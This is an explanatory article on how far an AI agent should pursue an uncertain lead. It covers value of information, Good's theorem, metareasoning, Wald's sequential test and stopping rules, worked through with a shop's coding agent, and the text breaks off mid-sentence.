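# How far should an AI agent pursue an uncertain lead? Value of information, stopping rules and budgets

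## What does an AI agent spend when it follows a lead?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses each step as it goes. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use agents to repair software, search the web, analyse data and manage purchases. The instructions for such work are rarely complete, so the agent has to guess at a cause or an answer, investigate the guess, and eventually decide whether to act on it, try another or give up.

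A guess of this kind is a lead, meaning a hypothesis that the agent could investigate or act on. How long to investigate before acting is a question in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Statisticians worked on it for factory inspection and clinical trials long before language models existed. The same mathematics applies to an AI agent, though investigating has some unusual drawbacks for an agent, and the agent sometimes invents the leads it follows.

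### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text, returns text and stops. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as such a model inside a lasting loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Suppose the checkout page of an online shop began to fail for some customers on Tuesday, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The model receives the request and a list of tools for opening files, searching them, running commands and editing code. It writes a few lines of reasoning and then a request to use one of the tools, say to open the error log. An ordinary program around the model, usually called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the whole text again, from the owner's request to the newest result, and writes its next step. This continues until the model reports that the job is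 done or the harness ends the run.

The log shows that the shop's software sometimes times out while waiting for its database. Such software often keeps the time limit in a configuration file, a file of settings that it reads when it starts, and the agent now suspects that someone set the limit too short. This lead may be right, or the database may simply be overloaded. The file may also not exist, because language models sometimes produce plausible details with no basis. A lead that rests on such a detail is a hallucinated lead. When the agent first writes down its suspicion, the text may contain nothing that distinguishes these cases.

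Nobody can say in advance how many resources an investigation will use, because its length depends on what the agent finds. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, but an agent, according to Foster, generates and revises its plan while it runs.

### Internal and external budgets

Following the lead uses computation, time, electricity, tool calls and money, and some steps may permanently change things outside the agent. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can predict the resources they will use, sorts these resources into two budgets. The internal budget is the agent's own computation, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Providers usually charge by the token. The external budget is whatever the agent's actions commit in the world, such as money, time or stock. In the shop, three pages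 of reasoning about the configuration file count against the internal budget. Renting a second database server to test the rival explanation counts against the external budget, as do the orders that the shop loses while the agent restarts it.

External budgets often have several parts that conflict. Lin and colleagues built a simulated warehouse in which an agent manages stock for 24 weeks under separate limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. Holding more stock raises revenue but fills the warehouse, and drawing on credit raises the cash balance now but requires repayments later.

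An action can also use very little of one budget and a great deal of the other. A command that deletes the shop's customer records is perhaps a dozen tokens long, so it would add almost nothing to a token count. Foster remarks that agents' actions consume real resources and can have effects that are difficult or impossible to undo. If an agent tests its lead by overwriting the only copy of the configuration file, no later step can recover the original, whereas reading the file ten times only wastes some computation.

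An agent's internal spending grows faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads the earlier text at each step. Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentStop* that coding work often requires a model to write thousands or tens of thousands of tokens, and that in information-seeking tasks the model often reads ten times as much text as it writes. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads everything each time, a run of 30 steps involves reading 930,000 tokens. Doubling the run to 60 steps nearly quadruples the reading, to about 3.7 million tokens. Providers reduce the work of rereading by storing the processed form of earlier text. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, lists one analyst's figures that put stored text at a tenth of the energy of fresh text. Even so, the fortieth step on a lead tends to take more computation than the fourth.

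In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a whole server while an agent worked through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in public software projects. Energy use per turn tended to rise during a task. Average power hardly changed, so the extra energy came from turns that took longer, which fits the growing amount of text to process. A task used about 2,989 kilojoules on average, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours, as much as a one-kilowatt heater uses in 50 minutes. At the server's average power, this corresponds to about 35 minutes of work. Much of that work was gathering information. File reads and text searches made up 37% of the agent's tool calls and edits 7%, while most of the rest were general commands such as running tests.

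That energy figure is probably high for a commercial service. Luo and colleagues ran one agent at a time on an otherwise idle server. The agent used 63 times as much energy per token written as the same server did when answering many chat requests in parallel. Bahi's reference value for one task delegated to a coding agent is much lower, at 150 watt-hours (range 60 to 290), though it was estimated from a user's token logs and assumed energy rates rather than metered. It is still about 440 times Bahi's value for a short chat answer.

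Agents already cost a lot where people use them heavily. Fortune (2026), citing an OpenAI blog post, reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that growth rate on the researchers' usage, valued at the prices outside customers pay. These totals include both useful work and dead ends.

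### Degrees of belief and expected utility

To decide whether to pursue a lead further, an agent needs to estimate how likely the lead is to be true. This probability is a degree of belief. The configuration file either caused the fault or did not, and there are no repeated trials to count, so a probability of 20% expresses how confident the agent is, given what it has seen so far, that the file caused the fault. Someone with that degree of belief would regard a bet at four to one against as fair.

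Bayes' rule states how the number should change when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the lead is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the lead is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the lead is false)

A 20% probability that the configuration file is the cause means odds of 1 to 4. The agent then finds that the failures began within minutes of an edit to the file. It would expect to find this 90% of the time if the file were the cause, and 30% of the time otherwise, because Tuesday's update changed many files at once. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability to 3/7, or about 43%.

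Reading the same entry a second time should leave the belief at 43%, because the entry would still be there whether or not the lead is true, which makes the ratio 1. A worse problem is that if the model made up the edit, or misjudged how often such coincidences occur, the formula still produces a precise but unfounded number.

Belief alone does not settle what to do, because mistakes differ in what they cost. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the point of view of whoever the agent works for. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let dollars stand for utility in the shop. Lengthening the waiting time gains $700 if it cures the fault and loses $140 if it does not, because the change slows the site down. At a probability of 3/7 the expected utility is

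(3/7 × $700) − (4/7 × $140) = $300 − $80 = $220.

If handing the fault to a human engineer is worth a sure $250, the agent should hand it over. The decision is close, because the edit would be the better choice at any probability above about 46%, so a cheap test on a copy of the shop could reverse it. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after such a test instead of before it. Dollars are a poor measure of very large or permanent losses. An owner who could not survive losing the customer records can give that outcome a utility far lower than its dollar value, and an agent using the same formula will then avoid even a small chance of it.

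### A cap, a price, or the agent's own judgement

Operating systems have limited the resources of running programs for decades. Foster observes that these limits come from outside the program, and that its end is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". Agents can be limited in the same way, but they can also, to some extent, weigh for themselves whether to stop.

A cap is a hard limit on the total resources an agent can use, at which point the harness stops it, whatever it is doing. Lin and colleagues set caps of 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle and 160 turns for software repairs. They count any run that exceeds a token cap as a failure, however close it was to the answer.

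A price is an amount per unit of resource that the agent itself counts against its goal. Before each step, the agent compares the expected gain with the total price of the resources the step will use, and it proceeds only if the gain is larger. The owner's monthly bill is not a price in this sense, because the agent doesn't consider it when choosing the next step.

The remaining option is to give the agent neither and leave it to its own judgement, perhaps with an instruction to stop when further work seems pointless. This needs no setup, but the agent then has to estimate its chances and decide how much its effort matters, and an operator may have little idea how it did either.

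A cap and a price can lead to opposite decisions about the same step. Suppose the shop's owner has set a cap of $50. With $10 spent, the agent considers a check that costs $3 and would improve the expected outcome by $2. The check fits under the cap, but an agent that counts every dollar spent as a dollar lost would decline it. Later, with $48 spent, another $3 check has an expected gain of $100. It is worth the price but would exceed the cap. A cap is the cruder guide to individual steps, but it limits spending even when the agent's estimates are badly wrong. A price works only through those estimates, so an agent that wrongly expects $100 from every next check will keep paying $3 until someone stops it. An operator can use both a cap and a price.

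### Over-commitment and premature abandonment

Over-commitment is continuing to pursue a lead when the expected value of further work no longer justifies the resources it takes. Premature abandonment is dropping a lead while further work is still worth those resources. Both depend on what the agent had reason to expect at the time, not on the outcome. A $20 check with a one-in-ten chance of saving $700 is worth making because its expected gain is $70, even though it will save nothing nine times out of ten. An agent that persists without good reason has over-committed even if it gets lucky.

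Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Halfway through, a run that will succeed can look much like one that will fail, so any rule for stopping sooner will end some of both. If the owner tells the agent to drop a suspect file after five fruitless checks instead of ten, the agent will waste fewer checks on files that aren't at fault, but it will also abandon the faulty file more often.

Lin and colleagues recorded agents' runs and asked the same agents at each turn how much more they would need or whether the task had become impossible. They then calculated the effect of stopping a run when the agent judged the task impossible. This would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in runs that failed. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because agents sometimes judged a task impossible in runs that later succeeded.

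Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose an operator has 100 tasks, 30 of which would fail at a cost of $5 each. On the most favourable pairing of those figures, early stopping saves $96 on the failures but loses 1.6 finished tasks, so it pays only if a finished task is worth less than about $60. For the shop's checkout page, at $700, the operator would do better not to stop runs early. With better estimates of which runs will fail, the agent could stop more failures for each success it gives up.

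## How much is it worth paying to find out whether a lead is true?

The shop's coding agent can lengthen the waiting time, which is worth $220 on average, or hand the fault to an engineer, which is worth a sure $250. Suppose it could first run a test on a copy of the shop that always shows whether the configuration file caused the fault. With probability 3/7, the test would confirm the lead, and the agent would lengthen the waiting time and gain $700. With probability 4/7, the test would rule the file out, and the agent would hand the fault over for $250. The average is about $443, which is $193 more than the $250 the agent would get by calling the engineer now. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than $193. If it costs more, the agent should call the engineer without testing.

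### The value of information

The $193 is the value of the information that this test provides. The same calculation works for any observation whose result the agent doesn't yet know, such as a test run, a search or a reply from a colleague. The agent averages over the possible results, using its present beliefs about how likely each one is:

value of information = average over results of (expected utility of the best action given that result) − (expected utility of the best action now)

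The formula leaves out the cost of the observation, so the agent compares the value with that cost afterwards. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the value of a statistical sample this way in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard set out the general idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Sezener's *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes Howard's work as addressing how much one should pay for a piece of information.

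Information has value only if it could change the decision. If the agent would choose the same action whatever the result, the two terms of the formula are equal and the value is zero. For example, the shop's agent should check which employee last edited the configuration file only if some answer would make it treat the fault differently.

### A lead with a 10% chance of being true

Take a lead that is true with probability 0.1. Acting on it costs 20 and yields 100 if the lead is true and nothing if it is false, so the agent ends up either 80 ahead or 20 behind. Without further evidence, the expected utility of acting is

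(0.1 × 80) − (0.9 × 20) = −10.

Dropping the lead is worth 0, so the agent drops it. If it could learn the truth first, it would act only when the lead was true, gaining 80 one time in ten. The value of perfect information is therefore 8.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, whether the lead is true or false. The chance of a true positive is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of a false positive is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A positive result therefore has a probability of 0.18, and after one the lead has a 50% chance of being true and acting on it is worth 30. After a negative result the chance is about 1%, and the agent drops the lead. The test is worth 0.18 × 30 = 5.4, so an agent should run it if it costs 3 but not if it costs 6.

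The same test can be worth nothing when the lead is less likely. If the starting probability is 2%, a positive result raises it only to about 16%. Acting costs 20 for a chance at 100, so it is worthwhile only above 20%, and the agent would drop the lead after either result. Perfect information would still be worth 1.6.

| Probability that the lead is true | Expected utility of acting untested | Value of perfect information | Value of the 90% test |
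|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −18 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 0 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 60 | 4 | 0 |

The test is worth most when the lead has a 20% chance of being true, where acting on it and dropping it are equally good choices. Below about 3%, a positive result is too weak to make the agent act, and above about 69%, a negative result is too weak to make it drop the lead. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, but the test is worth slightly less there than at 10% because acting is already clearly the better choice. These figures are for a single test. A test that could not change the decision by itself may still be worth running as the first of several.

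### A limit on total spending

The value of perfect information also limits what a whole investigation should cost, however many tests it involves. Write *N* for the expected utility of the best action now and *T* for the average expected utility if the agent learned the truth before choosing. The value of perfect information is *T* − *N*. An investigation can't tell the agent more than the truth, so before costs it yields at most *T* on average, and after costs at most *T* minus the expected cost. The best possible investigation must also yield at least *N*, because the agent always has the option of stopping at once. Together these give

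*N* ≤ *T* − expected cost, and so expected cost ≤ *T* − *N*.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that if an agent pays a fixed price for each computation, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by that price. If each check on the 10% lead costs 0.5, the best policy makes no more than 16 checks on average. The right amount is often far lower than this ceiling. If the only available check is the 90% test and the agent can run it only once, it should never pay more than 5.4 for it.

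An agent can spend more than the ceiling in a single run. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two options that each yield 1 if they succeed. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, which the agent initially considers equally likely. It can simulate the uncertain option before choosing. Each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, and each failure halves them.

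Suppose a simulation costs 0.005. The best policy is then to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. Learning the true rate would be worth 1/12, about the cost of 17 simulations. But whenever successes and failures are equal, the next two simulations leave them equal with probability 4/9 (the paper's figure of 1/3 is a slip). No fixed number of simulations is therefore enough for every run, and about one run in 660 costs more than 1/12. The agent makes no mistake in such a run, since each simulation was worth its cost when the agent ran it.

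The spending limit is only as accurate as the beliefs used to calculate it. If an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a file it invented exists, it will calculate a limit of 10 when it should spend nothing on the lead.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before deciding never lowers an agent's expected utility. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse would rather use a probability based on everything known about the race than one based only on the jockey's name. Ayer argued that the probability theory of the time could not explain this preference, since each probability was correct relative to its own evidence.

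Others had found the result earlier. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, Frank Ramsey left a proof in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage included one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

The proof compares two ways of choosing. An agent that decides now has to pick one action for every possible result. An agent that observes first can pick a different action for each result, and it can also pick the same one every time, so it can't do worse on average. In symbols, if *E* ranges over the possible results and *A* over the actions,

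Σ P(*E*) × max EU(*A* given *E*) ≥ max Σ P(*E*) × EU(*A* given *E*).

On the left, the agent chooses the best *A* for each *E*, and on the right it chooses one *A* for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that chooses the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well in total as one that applies a single regime everywhere. For the 10% lead, acting regardless of the result is worth −10, dropping the lead regardless of the result is worth 0, and acting only after a positive result is worth 5.4. The gain is above zero whenever some result the agent considers possible would change its choice.

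The theorem concerns averages, so free evidence can still leave the agent worse off in a particular case. With probability 0.09, the lead is false but the test comes out positive, and the agent loses 20 that it would have kept without the test. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, calls such evidence true but misleading. In expectation before the test, the agent loses 1.8 from these false positives and gains 7.2 from correct positives.

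Good's proof has several assumptions:

- The observation is free in every respect. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs.
- Making the observation does not affect anything on which the success of the actions depends.
- The agent learns exactly one of a set of results that exclude one another and cover every possibility, and what it learns is true.
- The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

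Almost everything an AI agent does uses time, money or other resources, but this is easy to correct for. Pettigrew subtracts the value of those resources from the gain, and the same method works when the amount used depends on what the agent finds.

The assumption about updating is harder to satisfy. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, notes that the proof works only if the agent's future self is certain to follow the Bayesian rules. Nothing guarantees that a language model will. An agent that reads every test result as a confirmation will always act on the 10% lead after the free test, and will lose 10 on average. Without the test, it would have dropped the lead and lost nothing.

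### When free evidence does harm

The theorem can also fail for agents that follow their own rules perfectly. Some of these failures come from how an agent weighs risk. In a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious agent may give the chance of a good outcome less weight than its probability. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function is the square. After a positive test on the 10% lead, acting is worth

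−20 + (0.5² × 100) = 5,

so the agent would act. Before the test, it rates the plan of testing and then acting on a positive result at

−20 + (0.91² × 20) + (0.09² × 80) ≈ −2.8.

Dropping the lead untested is worth 0, so the agent turns down a free test and would even pay a little to avoid one. Buchak (2010) accepts in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that gathering more evidence is not always rational, because the risk of misleading evidence can outweigh the gain from good evidence. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* extends the argument from good decisions to accurate beliefs. It argues that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can also be commendable when judged by accuracy. Someone who finds it absurd to pay for ignorance can take the same result as an objection to Buchak's theory.

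Another exception arises when an agent has only a range of probabilities for something, not a single one. If a lead has a 50% chance of being true and the same payoffs, acting on it is worth 30. An informant then offers a free opinion, but the agent has no idea how reliable the informant is, from always wrong to always right. If the informant calls the lead true, the probability that it is true equals the informant's reliability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same if the informant calls it false. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected utility across that range will drop the lead whatever it hears, and give up the 30.

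*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem fails in this setting under the plausible decision theories for it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value for an agent that judges options by their worst case, if the agent has to act on the signal. If it can instead adopt a plan that ignores the signal, the value is never negative.

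An observation can also change the thing the agent cares about. In Schwarz's example, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel for its suspense. Looking up the villain beforehand takes no effort but spoils the book. Similarly, a coding agent that restarts a server to see whether a fault persists may erase the only trace of the cause. Other people may also react to an inquiry. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can leave people worse off. A purchasing agent that asks a seller many questions about one part may reveal how badly its owner needs the part, and the seller may raise the price.

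Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. Someone glances at an unmarked clock with 60 possible hand positions and can judge the position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. If the hand is at 52, two of the three remaining positions are odd. A glance therefore always makes the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even look more likely. Suppose the person can bet on either answer for 60 cents, and a correct bet pays a dollar. They would decline both bets without looking, but would buy the losing one after looking. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example depends on a disputed account of what one learns from a blurred glimpse.

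A designer can avoid the trouble with risk weighting by having the agent maximise ordinary expected utility. Giving the agent single probabilities avoids the trouble with ranges, though single probabilities may be more precise than the evidence justifies. With either choice, an observation can still have side effects, which the agent has to predict and weigh along with the observation's other downsides.

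### The value of computation

An agent can also learn by thinking. Before it tests the configuration file, the shop's agent might reason for another page about whether a short time limit would produce the pattern of failures in the log. This can help because a real agent, unlike an ideal Bayesian reasoner, hasn't already drawn every conclusion that follows from its evidence. It can therefore treat the outcome of its reasoning as one more result that it doesn't yet know.

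Hay and colleagues trace this step to James Matheson, who applied Howard's idea to computation in 1968, and to Good, who independently proposed using it to control search in chess in the same year. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, around 1990. Their central quantity is the value of computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it for a single computation as

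value of computation = (expected utility of the best action after computing) − (expected utility of the best action now) − (cost of computing).

The first term is an average over the possible outcomes of the computation. Unlike the value of information, the value of a computation already includes its cost, so the agent should compute while some computation has a positive value and act when none does. If a page of reasoning were as reliable as the 90% test and cost 1, its value for the 10% lead would be 5.4 − 1 = 4.4. If it cost 6, its value would be −0.6, and the agent should drop the lead without doing the reasoning.

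The value of one computation may also depend on later ones. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado, who can run simulations of the damage. One simulation may not be convincing enough to call off an evacuation, but two or more might be. The full definition therefore assumes that the agent makes the best possible choices after the first computation, and it subtracts a penalty for every computation in the sequence. To calculate this value exactly, an agent would have to consider every course its reasoning might take.

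### Reasoning about how much to reason

That calculation uses the same resources. If an agent first had to calculate whether it was worthwhile, that would require a further calculation, and so on without end. Schwarz points out that if people always had to choose a method of deciding before they could decide, they would also need a method for choosing the method. Nobody goes through an infinite series of choices, so at some level a person or a program has to follow a procedure without first choosing it.

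Even one level of reasoning about how much to reason can take more computation than it saves. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) studied agents that have to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost when their actions have uncertain effects. It found that deciding how long to plan takes appreciably more computation than solving the problem outright. Both tasks remain technically feasible, because the time they need grows only as a power of the problem's size.

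Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, found harder cases, including two that are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large instance. One is dividing thinking time among several problems, even when the agent can predict exactly how much each extra minute will improve each solution. The other is deciding which of several options to examine first, even if each option allows at most one test and can turn out only good, neutral or bad.

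The result they considered most significant is about choosing tests to identify a single unknown. In their illustration, a robot stops at a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot. It can check whether it is inside a building, drop a small object and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is in a building, since only that test can identify the gap on its own. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and use the result to choose the second test. This plan is worth 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests is worth at most 1/3.

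The best first test therefore depends on how many tests the robot can still run, so it can't simply choose the most informative test each time. With three tests, a person can work out the best plan by hand. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. They did not intend this as an argument against metareasoning. The proofs cover only exact solutions in the worst case, so approximations could still be quick and usually good.

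Sezener compares the choice to training a neural network, where many quick, slightly wrong adjustments often do better than a few slow, exact ones. Perfect metareasoning can easily do worse than none, but a little can do better than either. The value of perfect information is useful here because it takes little work to calculate. For a lead that the agent would otherwise drop, it is the probability that the lead is true multiplied by the net gain from acting on a true one. If every check would use resources worth more than this, the agent can drop the lead without considering which checks to run.

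Callaway and colleagues built a method for estimating the benefit of continuing to compute. This benefit lies between the benefit of one more computation and the value of perfect information, which are both fairly easy to estimate. Their program learned from practice how to combine these two limits with the cost of computing. They tested it on a task in which an agent gathers noisy evidence and then predicts one of two outcomes. The task is small enough that the best possible policy can be calculated exactly, and the program scored at most 5.19% below it.

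An agent can also learn during training how much to reason, instead of calculating the value of each computation when it makes a decision. De Sabbata and colleagues had language models write several chains of reasoning for each question. They scored each chain by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token, and trained the models on the chains that scored above average. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way wrote an average of 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 when training rewarded only correct answers, and had about the same accuracy.

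## When should an agent stop working on a single lead?

An agent following a lead can decide after each step whether to go on, instead of deciding at the start how long to continue. It can compare the expected utility of the best action given its current evidence with the utility it can expect if it takes another step and chooses well from then on. It should stop as soon as stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. A stopping rule is any rule that determines, from what the agent knows so far, whether it continues or stops.

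The value of stopping is usually easy to work out, but the value of continuing is harder because it depends on when the agent will stop later. In some problems, however, the agent only needs to look one step ahead.

### The ticket machine

Kinniment's essay *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes an imaginary slot machine that prints tickets. Each ticket costs *c* and shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one, for a payoff equal to its number.

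Suppose the best ticket so far shows *b*. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − *b*, and when it does, the average improvement is half the remaining distance to 1. One more ticket therefore raises the payoff on average by

(1 − *b*) × (1 − *b*)/2 = (1 − *b*)²/2.

The player should buy while this is more than *c*, and cash in once the best ticket reaches

*b* = 1 − √(2*c*).

At a price of 0.02 the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five shows more than that, so the player buys five on average and pays 0.10 for them. The ticket they cash in is worth 0.9 on average, so their average profit is 0.8. A player who held out for 0.99 would need about 100 tickets and pay 2 for a prize that can't exceed 1. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, even the first isn't worth buying, since the average ticket is worth 0.5.

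The player only needs to look one ticket ahead here because their best ticket never gets worse. Once it shows 0.8, another ticket adds at most 0.02 on average, and no later ticket will add more. This is the simplest case of a one-step rule, a stopping rule that considers only the value of the next observation.

The player is maximising money throughout but appears to accept the first ticket that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. If tickets were free, the same player would keep buying in the hope of a perfect 1. As part of a proposal to make AI systems safer by penalising them for using computation, Kinniment replaces the tickets with plans that an agent generates and evaluates. The agent acts on the first plan above a threshold, and a larger penalty lowers the threshold.

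For the shop's coding agent, the tickets might be candidate repairs, each scored by how well it performs on a copy of the site. The formula assumes that the agent knows how good repairs tend to be and that each attempt is independent of the last. These assumptions seldom hold in practice. Five poor repairs in a row may mean that the agent has misunderstood the fault, so the sixth is likely to be poor too.

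### Wald's sequential test

A ticket shows exactly what it is worth, but evidence about a lead only makes that lead more or less probable. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis faced a problem of this kind during the Second World War, as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. According to a lecture that Coleman co-wrote, this problem led the statistician Abraham Wald to formulate sequential analysis. The usual practice was to fix the number of observations in advance. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a method in which the tester decides after each observation whether to take another.

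The tester keeps a likelihood ratio for all the results so far, and a high ratio favours the lead. Let α be the acceptable chance of accepting a false lead and β the acceptable chance of rejecting a true one. The tester accepts the lead once the ratio reaches about (1 − β)/α, rejects it once the ratio falls to about β/(1 − α), and keeps testing while the ratio is between these bounds.

With both error rates at 5%, the bounds are 19 and 1/19. With the 90% test, each positive result multiplies the ratio by 9 and each negative result divides it by 9. One positive result gives 9, below the upper bound, and two give 81, above it. A positive and a negative cancel out, so the agent stops when it has two more results of one kind than the other.

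Because the ratio jumps from 9 to 81, the agent is more accurate than it needed to be. It reaches the wrong answer in 1.2% of runs and uses 2.4 tests on average. An agent that fixed the number of tests beforehand would need five to be at least as accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with error rates as low needs fewer tests on average.

The multiplication is valid only if each result is new evidence. A coding agent that reruns an unchanged test on unchanged code and counts the result twice will reach a bound based on only one observation.

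Wald's bounds also don't depend on how plausible the lead was at the start or how harmful a mistake would be. Two more positive results than negative ones raise a lead's probability from 10% to 90%, but they raise a 2% lead only to 62%.

### When every test has a price

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, brought in both considerations. At each stage the agent either stops and takes a definite action or pays to sample again, and wrong actions have costs of their own. If *p* is the agent's current probability that the lead is true, the value of its position is

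value(*p*) = the larger of (expected utility of the best action now) and (average value after one more test − price of the test).

The value of a position appears on both sides of the equation because after the test the agent faces the same choice at a new probability. If the number of tests is limited, the agent can calculate the values after the last one, when it has to stop, and work backwards. Blackwell and colleagues gave explicit solutions for the case where there are two actions and every observation costs the same. The agent acts on the lead if its probability is above an upper threshold, drops it if the probability is below a lower threshold, and keeps testing in between.

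In the earlier example, the lead has a 10% chance of being true, and acting on it costs 20 and yields 100 if it is true. If each 90% accurate test costs 2, the agent still drops the lead after a negative result. A positive result raises the probability to 50%. Another test is then worth 5 and costs only 2, so the agent tests again before acting. If the second result is also positive, the probability rises to 90% and the agent acts, while a negative result returns the probability to the original 10%.

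This policy is worth 4.3 on average after subtracting the cost of the tests, compared with 3.4 if the agent could test only once. One negative result is enough for the agent to drop the lead, but it acts only when positives outnumber negatives by two, because the lead was improbable to begin with. If each test cost 5.2, the agent would act after a single positive, and if each cost more than 5.4, it would drop the lead without testing.

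### A search that may never pay

Many investigations produce no intermediate results. For example, an agent looking for an input that crashes a program either finds one or keeps looking, and such an input may not exist. A lead is "live" if there is something to find.

Suppose a lead is live with probability 0.5. While the agent works on a live lead, the payoff of 100 arrives at a rate of 0.5 an hour, which means that the average wait is two hours and that the chance in the next minute is always the same, however long the agent has waited. Work costs 5 an hour. At probability *p*, a further hour's work brings in money at a rate of

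*p* × 0.5 × 100 = 50*p*

and costs 5. The agent should quit when *p* falls to 0.1.

The probability falls because silence is evidence against the lead. A dead lead always produces silence, whereas a live one stays silent for *t* hours with probability e^(−0.5*t*). By Bayes' rule, the odds that the lead is live shrink by this factor. They start at 1 to 1 and have to reach 1 to 9, so

e^(−0.5*t*) = 1/9, and *t* = ln 9 / 0.5 ≈ 4.4 hours.

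For any starting probability *p*₀, rate λ, payoff *R* and hourly cost *k*, the quitting time is

*t* = (1/λ) × ln[ *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × (λ*R* − *k*)/*k* ],

and the agent should not start if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Looking one moment ahead is enough, as it was with the tickets. As long as nothing turns up, the lead only becomes less promising, and a success ends the search.

| Agent quits after | Chance of the payoff | Average cost | Average net gain |
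|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 4.5 | 15.2 |
| 2 hours | 32% | 8.2 | 23.4 |
| 4.4 hours | 44% | 15.4 | 29.0 |
| 8 hours | 49% | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| 12 hours | 50% | 35.0 | 14.9 |

Out of 100 such leads, 50 are dead, about 44 succeed within 4.4 hours, and the agent abandons about 6 that would have succeeded eventually. The agent is right to abandon those six, because saving them would require working longer on all the dead leads too, and the extra work would outweigh the value of the six.

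Multiplying the payoff by ten, to 1,000, extends the search only to 9.2 hours, because the probability that the lead is live falls quickly while nothing turns up. A lower success rate can either lengthen the search or rule it out. If live leads succeeded at a rate of 5 an hour, the agent should quit after 55 minutes, since a live lead would almost certainly have succeeded by then. At 0.25 an hour it should wait 5.5 hours, and at 0.1 an hour it should not begin at all.

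The starting probability also matters. By the same formula, an agent that is 99% sure of a hallucinated lead will search for 13.6 hours, spend 68 and find nothing. It will eventually stop, provided that it counts finding nothing as evidence against the lead.

Economists study a closely related problem called exponential bandits, after the slot machines once known as one-armed bandits. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models a player who divides time between a safe machine with a known income and a risky one that may be good or bad. The risky machine pays lump sums repeatedly at random moments if it is good and never pays if it is bad.

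That last feature changes the answer. Let the safe machine pay 5 an hour and a good risky machine pay 100 at a rate of 0.5 an hour, or 50 an hour on average. A player who cared only about immediate income would leave the risky machine when its probability of being good fell to 5/50, or 10%, the same figure as before. But a payment now also reveals that the machine is good, and the player can then collect from it indefinitely. The working-paper version, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), gives the best cut-off as

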